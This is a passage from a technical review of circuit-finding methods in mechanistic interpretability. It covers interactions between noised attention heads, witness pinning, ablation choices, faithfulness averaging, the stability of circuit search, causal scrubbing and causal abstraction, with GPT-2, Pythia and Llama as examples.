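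When an experimenter noises several components at once, the damage may differ from the sum of the separate losses. For two components A and B,

loss(A and B) = TIE_A + TIE_B + xINT(A, B)

where the last term is their cross-interaction. For a larger set, the loss is the sum of the single TIEs plus one cross-interaction for every subset with at least two members. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837 such subsets, so nobody can measure each term. The total is easy to obtain, though, by noising the whole set and subtracting the single effects. For the circuit heads, the single TIEs sum to 5.66, while noising all 26 together costs 4.75, so the cross-interactions add up to about −0.91.

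The sign of xINT works the opposite way from that of INT. If two components form an AND gate that contributes 1, noising either one causes a drop of 1 and noising both still causes a drop of 1, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If they form an OR gate, noising either one causes no drop and noising both causes a drop of 1, so xINT is +1. A chain behaves like an AND gate, because breaking either link stops the signal.

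Cross-interactions between IOI heads can be negative or positive. The four S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads that feed them, and all 36 cross-interactions are negative. The largest in magnitude is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, up to 0.630 for heads 8.6 and 10.7. This doesn't show that one head is a backup for the other, and in fact these heads don't replace each other. Noising 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.249 in the intact model but by only 0.619 once 8.6 is noised. A plausible reason is that the negative name mover relies on S-inhibition to find "Mary", so it lowers the logit difference less when an S-inhibition head is noised.

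MLPs interact in similar ways. In the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, noising by mean ablation gave a loss of 0.374 for MLP1, 0.517 for MLP2 and 1.107 for both. The separate losses sum to 0.891, so the cross-interaction is 0.216. Its positive sign suggests that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1. The paper that first described this circuit treated its early MLPs mainly as a chain, but its experiments did not ablate combinations.

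Interactions also vary a lot between prompts. In the first version of the paper, which used mean ablation for IOI, the standard deviation across prompt pairs was 2.21 for the heads' summed PIEs, 2.69 for the summed INTs and 3.07 for the summed cross-interactions. A researcher who tests only a few prompts could therefore get the size of an interaction badly wrong.

### The circuit against the rest

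The formula for two components also works for two sets of components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the IOI circuit and the remaining heads.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.68 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 | 1.44 |

Noising the circuit does more damage than noising every head, as Shi and colleagues had also found. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52. Its magnitude is more than two thirds of the loss from noising every head.

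Noising the heads in two stages shows the source of the interaction. When the circuit is intact, noising the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44, so their clean outputs help. When the circuit is already noised, noising the other heads as well reduces the total drop in score from 4.75 to 3.68, a gain of 1.07. Their clean outputs lower the score in this case because the heads mix clean information with the circuit's corrupted values.

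A faithfulness test measures only the drop of 1.44 from noising the complement. On a scale where noising every head scores 0, the circuit is 61% faithful, since (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61. Noising the circuit causes a drop of more than twice the remaining 2.24, so the circuit's effect can't be found by subtracting the complement's effect from the total.

The inference would fail even if the complement had passed perfectly. If noising it cost nothing, the formula would require only that

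TIE_C + xINT(C, R) = 3.68

A model with a faithfulness of 1 could have a circuit TIE of 3.68 and no interaction, a TIE of 0 and an interaction of 3.68 (if the complement can fully replace the circuit), or a TIE of 4.75 and an interaction of −1.07. Finding that the complement adds little while the circuit is working therefore doesn't show that the circuit is all that matters, because that claim also covers what happens when the circuit isn't working. To support it, a researcher also has to noise the circuit and check that the cross-interaction is small.

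### Pinning witnesses

One response to interactions is to hold some of the other components still. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), a team that Vaidyanathan led with Rafal Urbaniak calls these components witnesses, a term from theories of actual causality. The experimenter noises a set M on a clean prompt and pins a set W of later components to their clean values. The effect is

Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′), W(x))

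In the earlier model with components P, Q and K, where K is an idle backup for Q, noising Q lowers the output by only 0.3 because K makes up for the rest. Pinning K to its clean value of 0 increases the drop to 1, which is Q's full contribution.

The choice of witness matters, however. P acts only through Q, so if the experimenter noises P and pins Q, the output doesn't change and P looks irrelevant. Pinning doesn't distinguish a backup that compensates for a component from a relay that carries its signal.

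Since nobody knows in advance which components to pin, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over random choices, both of the noised set and of the witnesses. They call the result the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). Computing it for every head by sampling is slow, so their search method, JuntaLearner, learns a ranking instead:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it.
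2. Draw sets of a fixed size, noise each one on clean prompts and measure the damage, with or without witnesses.
3. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the damage.
4. When the ranking settles or the stage runs out of steps, move on to smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the standard sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
5. Rank the heads by the gradients they received over the whole run, limiting the influence of any single step.

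The large early sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and the small later ones help separate the individual contributions.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues judge a ranking of heads by three curves, plotted for circuits made of the top-ranked heads. Faithfulness is the performance that remains without the circuit's complement, and kill is the performance lost without the circuit. Net compares the performance lost on the task when the circuit's heads are noised with the average loss on other tasks. It is 0 when the two losses are equal and ideally 1.

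Net scores can show a failure that kill scores can't. On Qwen3 1.7B, a version of EAP-IG that ranks heads by signed score matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top heads overlapped heavily between tasks, which suggests that it had found components that the tasks share.

To turn a curve into one number, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the circuit recognition score (CRS):

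CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

Here h(ℓⱼ) is the height of the curve at circuit size ℓⱼ, and the weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. This spacing gives small circuits more weight than they have in CPR and CMD. A circuit also gets no credit for rising above 1. In one comparison of two curves, the first stayed at zero until the circuit included about 1% of the components and then rose above 1, while the second was high from the start. The first curve did better on both CPR and CMD, but the second did better on CRS, scoring 0.76 against 0.59.

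The weights strongly favor small sizes. Kill and net usually cover the top 1 to 25 heads, and the first head alone makes up about a fifth of the score. So a kill CRS of 0.67 is an average over many sizes, most of them too small to hold a whole circuit, and doesn't mean that the final circuit is 67% necessary.

### Fifteen comparisons

The main comparison covers five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, arithmetic, induction and tracking which object is in which box) in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only attention heads are candidates. The table shows CRS averaged over the 15 combinations of task and model, and its last column gives the lowest net score.

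| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The tuned row overstates JuntaLearner's performance, because for each task, model and measure it uses the configuration that scored highest on that measure. The default row is fairer, and it puts JuntaLearner only 0.01 ahead of one-at-a-time noising on kill and net, and level with it on faithfulness. Large interactions therefore don't necessarily make a simple ranking useless. JuntaLearner has a clearer lead on Llama, where it beat every baseline on all three measures when the tasks were pooled. It was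 also much faster on Llama, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for noising each of the 1,024 heads, but it was slower on the two smaller models.

The comparison with Matryoshka Attribution is more directly relevant to sufficiency and necessity. Matryoshka Attribution trains by noising the circuit's complement, as a faithfulness test of sufficiency does, while JuntaLearner trains by noising the circuit, as the kill test of necessity does. Matryoshka Attribution beat the JuntaLearner default on faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, and its worst faithfulness score, 0.42, was better than any other method's worst. The default did better on kill in 12 combinations and on net in 13.

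The results were similarly split on the benchmark *MIB*, over 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CRS for faithfulness, and JuntaLearner did better on kill and net by every summary. But JuntaLearner was far ahead on faithfulness by CMD, with 1 − CMD adding up to 9.1 over the 12 combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the opposite training objectives may explain the division. This is plausible, since each method does best on the test it was trained for. But they compared only one method of each kind, and the two differ in other ways. The faithfulness advantage is also slight, and the average scores of 0.58 and 0.59 actually favour JuntaLearner. A cleaner experiment would train the same method twice and change only which set it noises.

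### Where pinning made things worse

The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 572 training configurations and estimated that pinning every eligible witness lowers kill, faithfulness and net on both GPT-2 small and Llama. These estimates were only 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations below zero, so the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. On Qwen3, pinning lowered kill by 1.8 standard deviations and faithfulness by 2.5, but raised net by 0.7. The configurations with the best net scores on all five Qwen3 tasks used pinning. Starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones produced more consistent gains.

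Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't have a full explanation. Blocked relays are one possible cause, since pinning the name movers would hide the S-inhibition heads just as pinning Q hides P. The tests themselves may also be responsible. With pinning, a head gets credit even if the model can repair its loss, but the experimenter measures kill with nothing pinned, so the model repairs the loss and the ranking scores badly. Noising the three name movers has an effect of only 0.14 in these experiments, so a ranking that puts them first may describe the intact model well and still do poorly on kill.

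### Two pictures of the backup heads

Noising underrates both the backup name movers and the name movers, but it underrates the name movers so much more that the backups look more important. The single-head PIEs sum to 1.07 for the eight backups and 4.48 for the three name movers, while the corresponding TIEs sum to 0.45 and 0.20. The first version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that noising underrates the backups, and *Slaying the Hydra* reports that it ranks them above the name movers, so the two claims are compatible.

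The papers still differ on whether the eight heads act as a group. *Slaying the Hydra* scores them as one group, and Gong and colleagues froze them together. The revised version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports each head's cross-interaction with the name movers separately. Adding this to the head's TIE gives the damage from noising that head after the name movers are removed.

| Backup head | INT | Damage, name movers intact | Damage, name movers noised |
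|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 9.7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 11.2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 11.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |

Most of the growth is in heads 11.2 and 10.2. Head 11.2 normally pushes towards "John", so noising it helps the model, but noising it does harm once the name movers are gone. Its INT is almost exactly zero. Head 10.10 matters no more after the name movers are gone than before, even though its INT is the most negative of the eight, as one would expect of a backup. Looking for backups by the sign of INT would therefore lead to the wrong heads.

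Noising the name movers can't change what heads 9.0 and 9.7 write, because name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, where all heads read the same input in parallel, and name mover 10.0 is in a later layer. Any growth in the effect of 9.0 and 9.7 must therefore come from how later components and the final normalisation treat their unchanged output. When Gong and colleagues scored their search for dormant backups, they counted both heads among the eight to be found, although neither can become active in response to the name movers failing.

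## How much does the verdict depend on how the ablation is done?

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87% comes from one way of ablating everything outside the circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method that a careful researcher might have chosen. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The team concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the circuit.

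An ablation can be described by six choices. The starting prompt and the set of units to overwrite determine which of the four circuit tests is run. The other four choices are the size of the units (such as whole heads or single neurons), whether to overwrite nodes, edges or entire paths, which values to insert, and at which token positions. Researchers also have to decide how to average the results. Later work, most of it from 2026, has found that results in newer models are similarly sensitive to how the ablation is done, and has checked whether a repeated search finds the same circuit.

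### Nodes, edges and branches

When an experimenter noises the complement, the circuit gets credit for every route from the prompt to the output that avoids the overwritten parts. The effect through those routes is the direct effect, PDE_R, so what counts as direct depends on which parts the experimenter overwrites.

Suppose a proposed circuit consists of two routes, A → B → D and E → B → F, where each letter is a component. Node ablation overwrites the outputs of all other components but leaves every connection among these five intact. Edge ablation also overwrites the connections that aren't in the circuit. Branch ablation goes further by treating each complete path separately, with its own copy of every component on that path.

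| Route | Claimed by the circuit? | Node ablation | Edge ablation | Branch ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → D | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| A → B → F | No | Open | Open | Closed |
| A → D | No | Open | Closed | Closed |

Edge ablation can't block the path A → B → F, because both of its edges are in the circuit. Branch ablation can, by giving the copy of B that feeds F a corrupted value from A. Branch ablation is part of causal scrubbing, a strict test of whether an explanation of a circuit is right. It is rarely practical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the model, even before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left branch ablation out of their experiments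 for this reason.

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by ablating nodes, so some connections that are not in their graph stayed active, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, they removed these connections, which had been lowering the score, and it rose from 87% to about 150%. The circuit as drawn prefers the right name much more strongly than the full model does, so it matches the model less well than the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested.

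Keeping connections outside the claimed circuit can also raise its score. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then a repeat of its beginning, and has to copy the next word. They used the search method ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only those ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

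The largest gaps must come from sets of edges that perform worse than the complete circuits in the four larger models. On the kind of prompts used to find them, those circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy with only their own edges. The models were right at least 92.9% of the time, so the extra edges could add at most about 26 points. Still, a gap of 85 points means the selected edges alone gave the right answer on at most 15% of prompts, while a test of the same components could have given a nearly perfect score.

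The verdict on the docstring circuit depends on whether nodes or edges are ablated and on which values replace the originals. With node ablation and resampled values, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. These accuracies are close, but the circuit and the full model may have been right on different prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit did much worse when they resampled edges, and much better when they replaced the edges' values with means.

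The scores also depended on token positions. Both circuits specify the positions at which each head acts. Enforcing those positions raised the scores for IOI but sharply lowered them for the docstring circuit, which suggests that the docstring heads have important effects at positions the circuit omits.

Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if a circuit consists of edges, and enforcing token positions if it specifies them. The test then covers the circuit that the researchers proposed, but they must still choose which values to insert.

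### What the replacement values remove

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including information that is the same on every prompt. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Replacing the component's output with a mean or resampled value removes only what varies across the reference prompts, so the choice of those prompts helps define the task.

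For IOI, means over ABC prompts preserve the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who also want to include the mechanism that detects that a name is needed. They later accepted that means over ordinary web text should work just as well, because the next word in web text usually isn't a name. What the averaged prompts have in common matters more than whether the inserted value is a mean.

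The choice of ablation can change whether an edge counts as part of a circuit. X-Proportion, a small model compiled with Tracr, outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The attention head in its second layer uses one edge from the input only to get the position of each token, and these positions are the same for every sequence of a given length. Resampling the edge therefore inserts the same positions and changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the edge has to be included.

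An earlier study used this model to compare three methods for finding circuits, and all three seemed to miss part of the "true" circuit. The study had defined that circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the methods searched by resampling, and two of them scored nodes instead of edges. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit needed under resampling and made all three methods work on edges, each one recovered it perfectly, so the apparent errors had come from these mismatches.

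In trained models, the choice of replacement values can determine whether a circuit seems to work. Makou and colleagues tested their circuits with resampled values, means over the corrupted prompts, and zeros. With resampling, the circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With means, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, depending on the model. With zeros, it was near chance in the larger models. ACDC had selected the circuits' edges by resampling, which does not favor keeping edges that carry information common to all the prompts.

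*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar problem with docstring circuits found by resampling. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Mean ablation had given the original docstring circuit higher scores, so no one kind of value can be assumed to always score higher. The paper suggests that the choice matters more when the experimenter ablates more edges, since the circuits that still scored well under other kinds of ablation generally contained most of the model.

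If so, tests of necessity should often be less sensitive than tests of sufficiency, because a circuit is usually much smaller than its complement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a result that fits this prediction. It studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 gives 7. Ablating a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the inserted values were zeros, means or values from a specific prompt.

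Zero ablation can also make the wrong heads look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle low-resource languages, found that in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper attributes this either to redundant heads in the model or to the zeroing of heads that interfered with the answer.

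Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of important words and use the resulting activations as the corrupted values. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a word by a similar one, restoring one IOI head at a time. With the probability of the right name as the score, word replacement identified one of the three name movers, neither of the two main duplicate token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise identified no name movers, one of the duplicate token heads and two of the S-inhibition heads. It also made duplicate token head 0.10, which normally helps, look harmful. The noise largely removed this head's usual attention pattern, probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, so that the model still runs on normal text.

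### Is a mean a cheap substitute for resampling?

Commenting on the work of Miller and colleagues, Gross asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. Miller replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods replace activations with other values. He added that one reason to prefer means is that resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer.

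Gross then explained that he had imagined a more expensive procedure. With f(c, r) again standing for the output, c for the circuit's values and r for the complement's, there are three things an experimenter could compute from many corrupted prompts:

mean ablation: f(c, E[r])

resampling from one prompt: f(c, r)

average over all prompts: E[f(c, r)]

E stands for an average over the corrupted prompts. Gross saw the first two as approximations that take less compute than the third, which measures how well the circuit typically performs when the rest of the model carries irrelevant information.

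If f is linear in r, mean ablation gives exactly the same result as the full average, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose r is 2 on half of the corrupted prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later neuron outputs r when r is positive and 0 when r is negative. The mean of r is 0, so the neuron outputs 0 under mean ablation. Resampling gives 2 or 0, and the average over all prompts is 1. Mean ablation has set r to a value that none of the prompts produces. Resampling from one prompt avoids this for a single component, but the result depends heavily on the prompt, so an experimenter should repeat it with many prompts.

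The number of prompts used to compute the mean also matters. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts, and that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, while a mean over many only removes information. Resampling, which amounts to a mean over one prompt, gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges.

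Another argument for mean ablation is practical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can put a model in unusual states and remove variation it depends on, but reports that it leads to much more complete circuits than patching with matched prompts. This would make sense if the means come from varied text, because patching with matched prompts preserves whatever the prompts have in common, so a circuit can omit the parts that compute it.

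### Necessary under both methods, sufficient under one

In the Sports Players circuit, the choice of ablation value can change the answer to one question but not another. Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball, and the corrupted prompt names a player of a different sport. The score is how often the right sport has the highest logit of the three, so guessing would give 33%.

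The circuit identified many of the sports when the complement was mean-ablated, but accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues resampled the complement instead. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods. So the circuit looks necessary either way, but whether it looks sufficient depends on the values in the complement.

Part of the difference arises because the two methods set the zero point differently. Mean-ablating the whole model removes the information about the player, so its answer is a guess. Resampling the whole model makes it answer for the other player, which is always wrong. A score of 0% with the complement resampled therefore means that the corrupted information outside the circuit overrode the clean information inside it.

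That alone can't explain both resampling results. Suppose the circuit and the complement worked independently, and each pushed the output toward its player's sport by a fixed amount. Whichever pushed harder would determine the answer. If the complement pushed harder with corrupted values, it would also push harder with clean ones, and the model would still give the right sport when the circuit was resampled.

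A component outside the circuit that copies the circuit's answer would explain all the results. Suppose the circuit looks up the sport and promotes it with a strength of 1, and a later component copies the answer and promotes it with a strength of 2.

| Ablated part | Resampled values | Mean values |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | Circuit pushes 1 for the right sport, copy pushes 2 for the wrong one: wrong | Circuit pushes 1 for the right sport, copy has no preference: right |
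| Circuit | Both push for the wrong sport: wrong | Neither has a preference: chance |

Nobody has confirmed that this happens in Pythia, but it fits the purpose of the original work. The researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not every component that carries it to the output. So Miller and colleagues say that the 0% doesn't refute the original hypothesis. It would count against a claim that the circuit does the whole task by itself.

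### Two ways to average

The IOI circuit's 87% is one average divided by another, and Arora and colleagues also divide averages. For animacy, Punzo and colleagues instead calculated the share for each prompt and then averaged the shares. The two procedures can give very different results.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
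| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.1 | 290% |

In this invented example, the circuit is off by 0.8 on both prompts, but the errors cancel, so the ratio of averages is 2.1 / 2.1 = 100%. The average of ratios is 290%, because the full model's value on the second prompt is so small that the same error is a large percentage of it. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios.

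They consider the average of ratios more natural, but the ratio of averages isn't always the more moderate figure. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on 51 prompts and −1 on 49, while the circuit's is always 1. The model's average is only 0.02, so the ratio of averages is 1 / 0.02, or 5,000%. The average of ratios is (51 − 49) / 100, or 2%. Neither figure shows that the circuit agrees with the model on about half of the prompts. Reporting the error on each prompt would make this obvious.

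Some individual IOI prompts have scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points. Scores also differed depending on whether the first clause named the subject or the indirect object first. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, since otherwise researchers may have partly selected the circuit to balance very high scores against very low ones.

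Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reply that most of this variation is harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as how far a prompt's share is from 1, and find that it tends to be high where changing the prompt has little effect on the full model, because dividing by a small total effect inflates an ordinary error.

This convincingly explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which require a tiny denominator. It is less convincing for the middle half of the IOI scores, because the full model usually has a clear preference on that task. A tiny denominator wouldn't explain why a circuit recovers half of the logit difference on one ordinary prompt and all of it on another.

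### Would the same search find the same circuit again?

All of these tests start from a circuit that has already been found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how stable the search for that circuit is. A search estimates the importance of each edge from a sample of prompts, so the paper treats the resulting circuit as an estimate that needs a measure of uncertainty.

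They began with GPT-2 small, noising every edge on every prompt to measure its exact effect. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. In either case, a large sample makes the error in a single edge's average effect small. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the error to about 5% of the mean. But when many edges have similar scores near the cut-off, small errors determine which of them get into the circuit.

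To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrapped datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset at random with replacement. They also ran it on new datasets of the same general kind and on paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

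| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The rows aren't directly comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, where circuit errors were high in both Llama models. Over the five model and task combinations in all three rows, the average indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between bootstrapping and the other changes is larger than it appears in the table.

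It is also surprising that resampling the same prompts disrupted the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. In the base Llama model, the IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone probably can't explain this difference, so the experiments may have differed in other ways.

The choice of search settings mattered too. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found under seven combinations of settings with the most typical circuit among them. The index fell as low as 0.086 for the greater-than task and 0.071 for IOI. These values are so low partly because the circuits are tiny. The greater-than circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three, while the IOI circuits had six and nine edges and shared one. Those IOI circuits also gave a different answer from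 the model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how stable better circuits are.

Circuits also changed with the strength of the corruption. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings in GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. A circuit found at one noise level might therefore differ from one found at a slightly different level.

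Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap experiment met this standard. That was GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which scored 1.00, but its circuit appears to have had only one edge. The index also counts all edges equally, so it can be low even if the most important edges appear in every sample, and they acknowledge that a stable core may exist.

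Some of the instability comes from the way the search scores edges, and better scoring reduces it. EAP-IG averages its gradients as if the edge's activation changed by the same amount at each step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Wu and colleagues' new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that actually occurs in that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays there, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, while CEAP gives it 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is its real contribution.

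Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful. But Wu and colleagues ran the comparison separately for each sentence template because different templates led to different circuits, and better scoring does not remove that variation.

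## Does passing the tests reveal the mechanism?

Even if every search returned the same circuit and that circuit passed all four tests, the results would show only where in the model the behaviour arises. Explaining how it arises also requires describing what each part computes, for example that a head signals which name has already occurred.

None of the four tests checks what a component computes. In each one, the experimenter copies a component's whole activation from one run into another and reads the output. The score depends on the prompts and on which components are in the circuit, not on how the researcher describes them. If Wang and colleagues had swapped their descriptions of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, the IOI circuit would have scored the same. Their evidence for these roles came from other experiments, such as one in which they reversed the position of the repeated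 name but kept its identity.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a description of what the components compute. The researcher writes down a simple computation with named variables and states which component computes each variable. If a component computes only its variable, then its activations on any two inputs that give the variable the same value should be interchangeable. The test makes such exchanges and checks that the model still works:

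1. Choose an input and work out the value of each variable on it.
2. For each component in the hypothesis, choose another input at random on which its variable has the same value, and use the activation from that input. Apply the same rule to whatever feeds the component.
3. Give everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant its values on random inputs.
4. Repeat for many inputs and compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

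Step 3 alone is ordinary complement ablation with resampled values. Step 2 is what tests the description.

An invented model shows the difference. It reads two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two components, U and V, perform the whole computation.

| a, b | U = a OR b | V = a AND b | Output = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
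| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher finds the circuit {U, V} but wrongly claims that U detects "a but not b", V detects "b but not a", and the output is 1 if either detector is on. This account predicts the right output for all four inputs. Ablating everything except U and V changes nothing, so the circuit gets a perfect score, and it passes the other three tests too.

Scrubbing exposes the mistake. The claimed variable for V is 0 on both the input 1, 0 and the input 1, 1, so when the model runs on 1, 0, the experimenter may give V its activation from 1, 1. But that activation is 1, so the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 1. Averaged over all the permitted exchanges, the scrubbed model is right 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% with the correct description.

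A hypothesis can still pass scrubbing by being too detailed. If the researcher claimed that V records the exact values of both a and b, no two inputs would count as equivalent for V. The researcher could then never give V an activation from a different input, and the claim would pass even though V has the same value on three of the four inputs. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis permits many exchanges. Averaging can also hide errors, because exchanges that raise the score on some inputs can offset exchanges that lower it on others. The full procedure is rarely practical, because it requires branch ablation.

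### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing only makes exchanges that should leave the behaviour intact. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, also covers exchanges that should change it. The researcher proposes an algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a set of neurons, and picks two inputs, a base and a source. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the base input but sets a variable's neurons to the values they take on the source input. The researcher then runs the algorithm on the base input with the same variable set to its source value, and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of input pairs for which the outputs match.

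The operation on the network is the same as in activation patching. In the four circuit tests, the expected result is always either the clean or the corrupted behaviour, whereas here the algorithm predicts the result of each exchange. In the model above, suppose the base is 0, 0 and the source is 1, 1, and the experimenter exchanges V. The correct description predicts 0 − 1 = −1. The network does output −1, although no ordinary input produces that value. The mistaken description predicts 0, and its predictions for exchanges of V are right for only 9 of the 16 combinations of base and source.

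Real models have too many combinations to try, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample. They also have to think of the right algorithm first, and there is no systematic method for choosing candidates. Searching for the neurons that match a candidate then takes a lot of computation. Distributed Alignment Search reduces this computation by using gradient descent to find the match, and it lets several neurons jointly represent one variable. But IIA still assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the network's activations, which may not be true of real models.

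### More than one explanation can fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such criteria guarantee a unique explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where it means that the data and assumptions determine a model's parameters uniquely. They trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same function as the example above.

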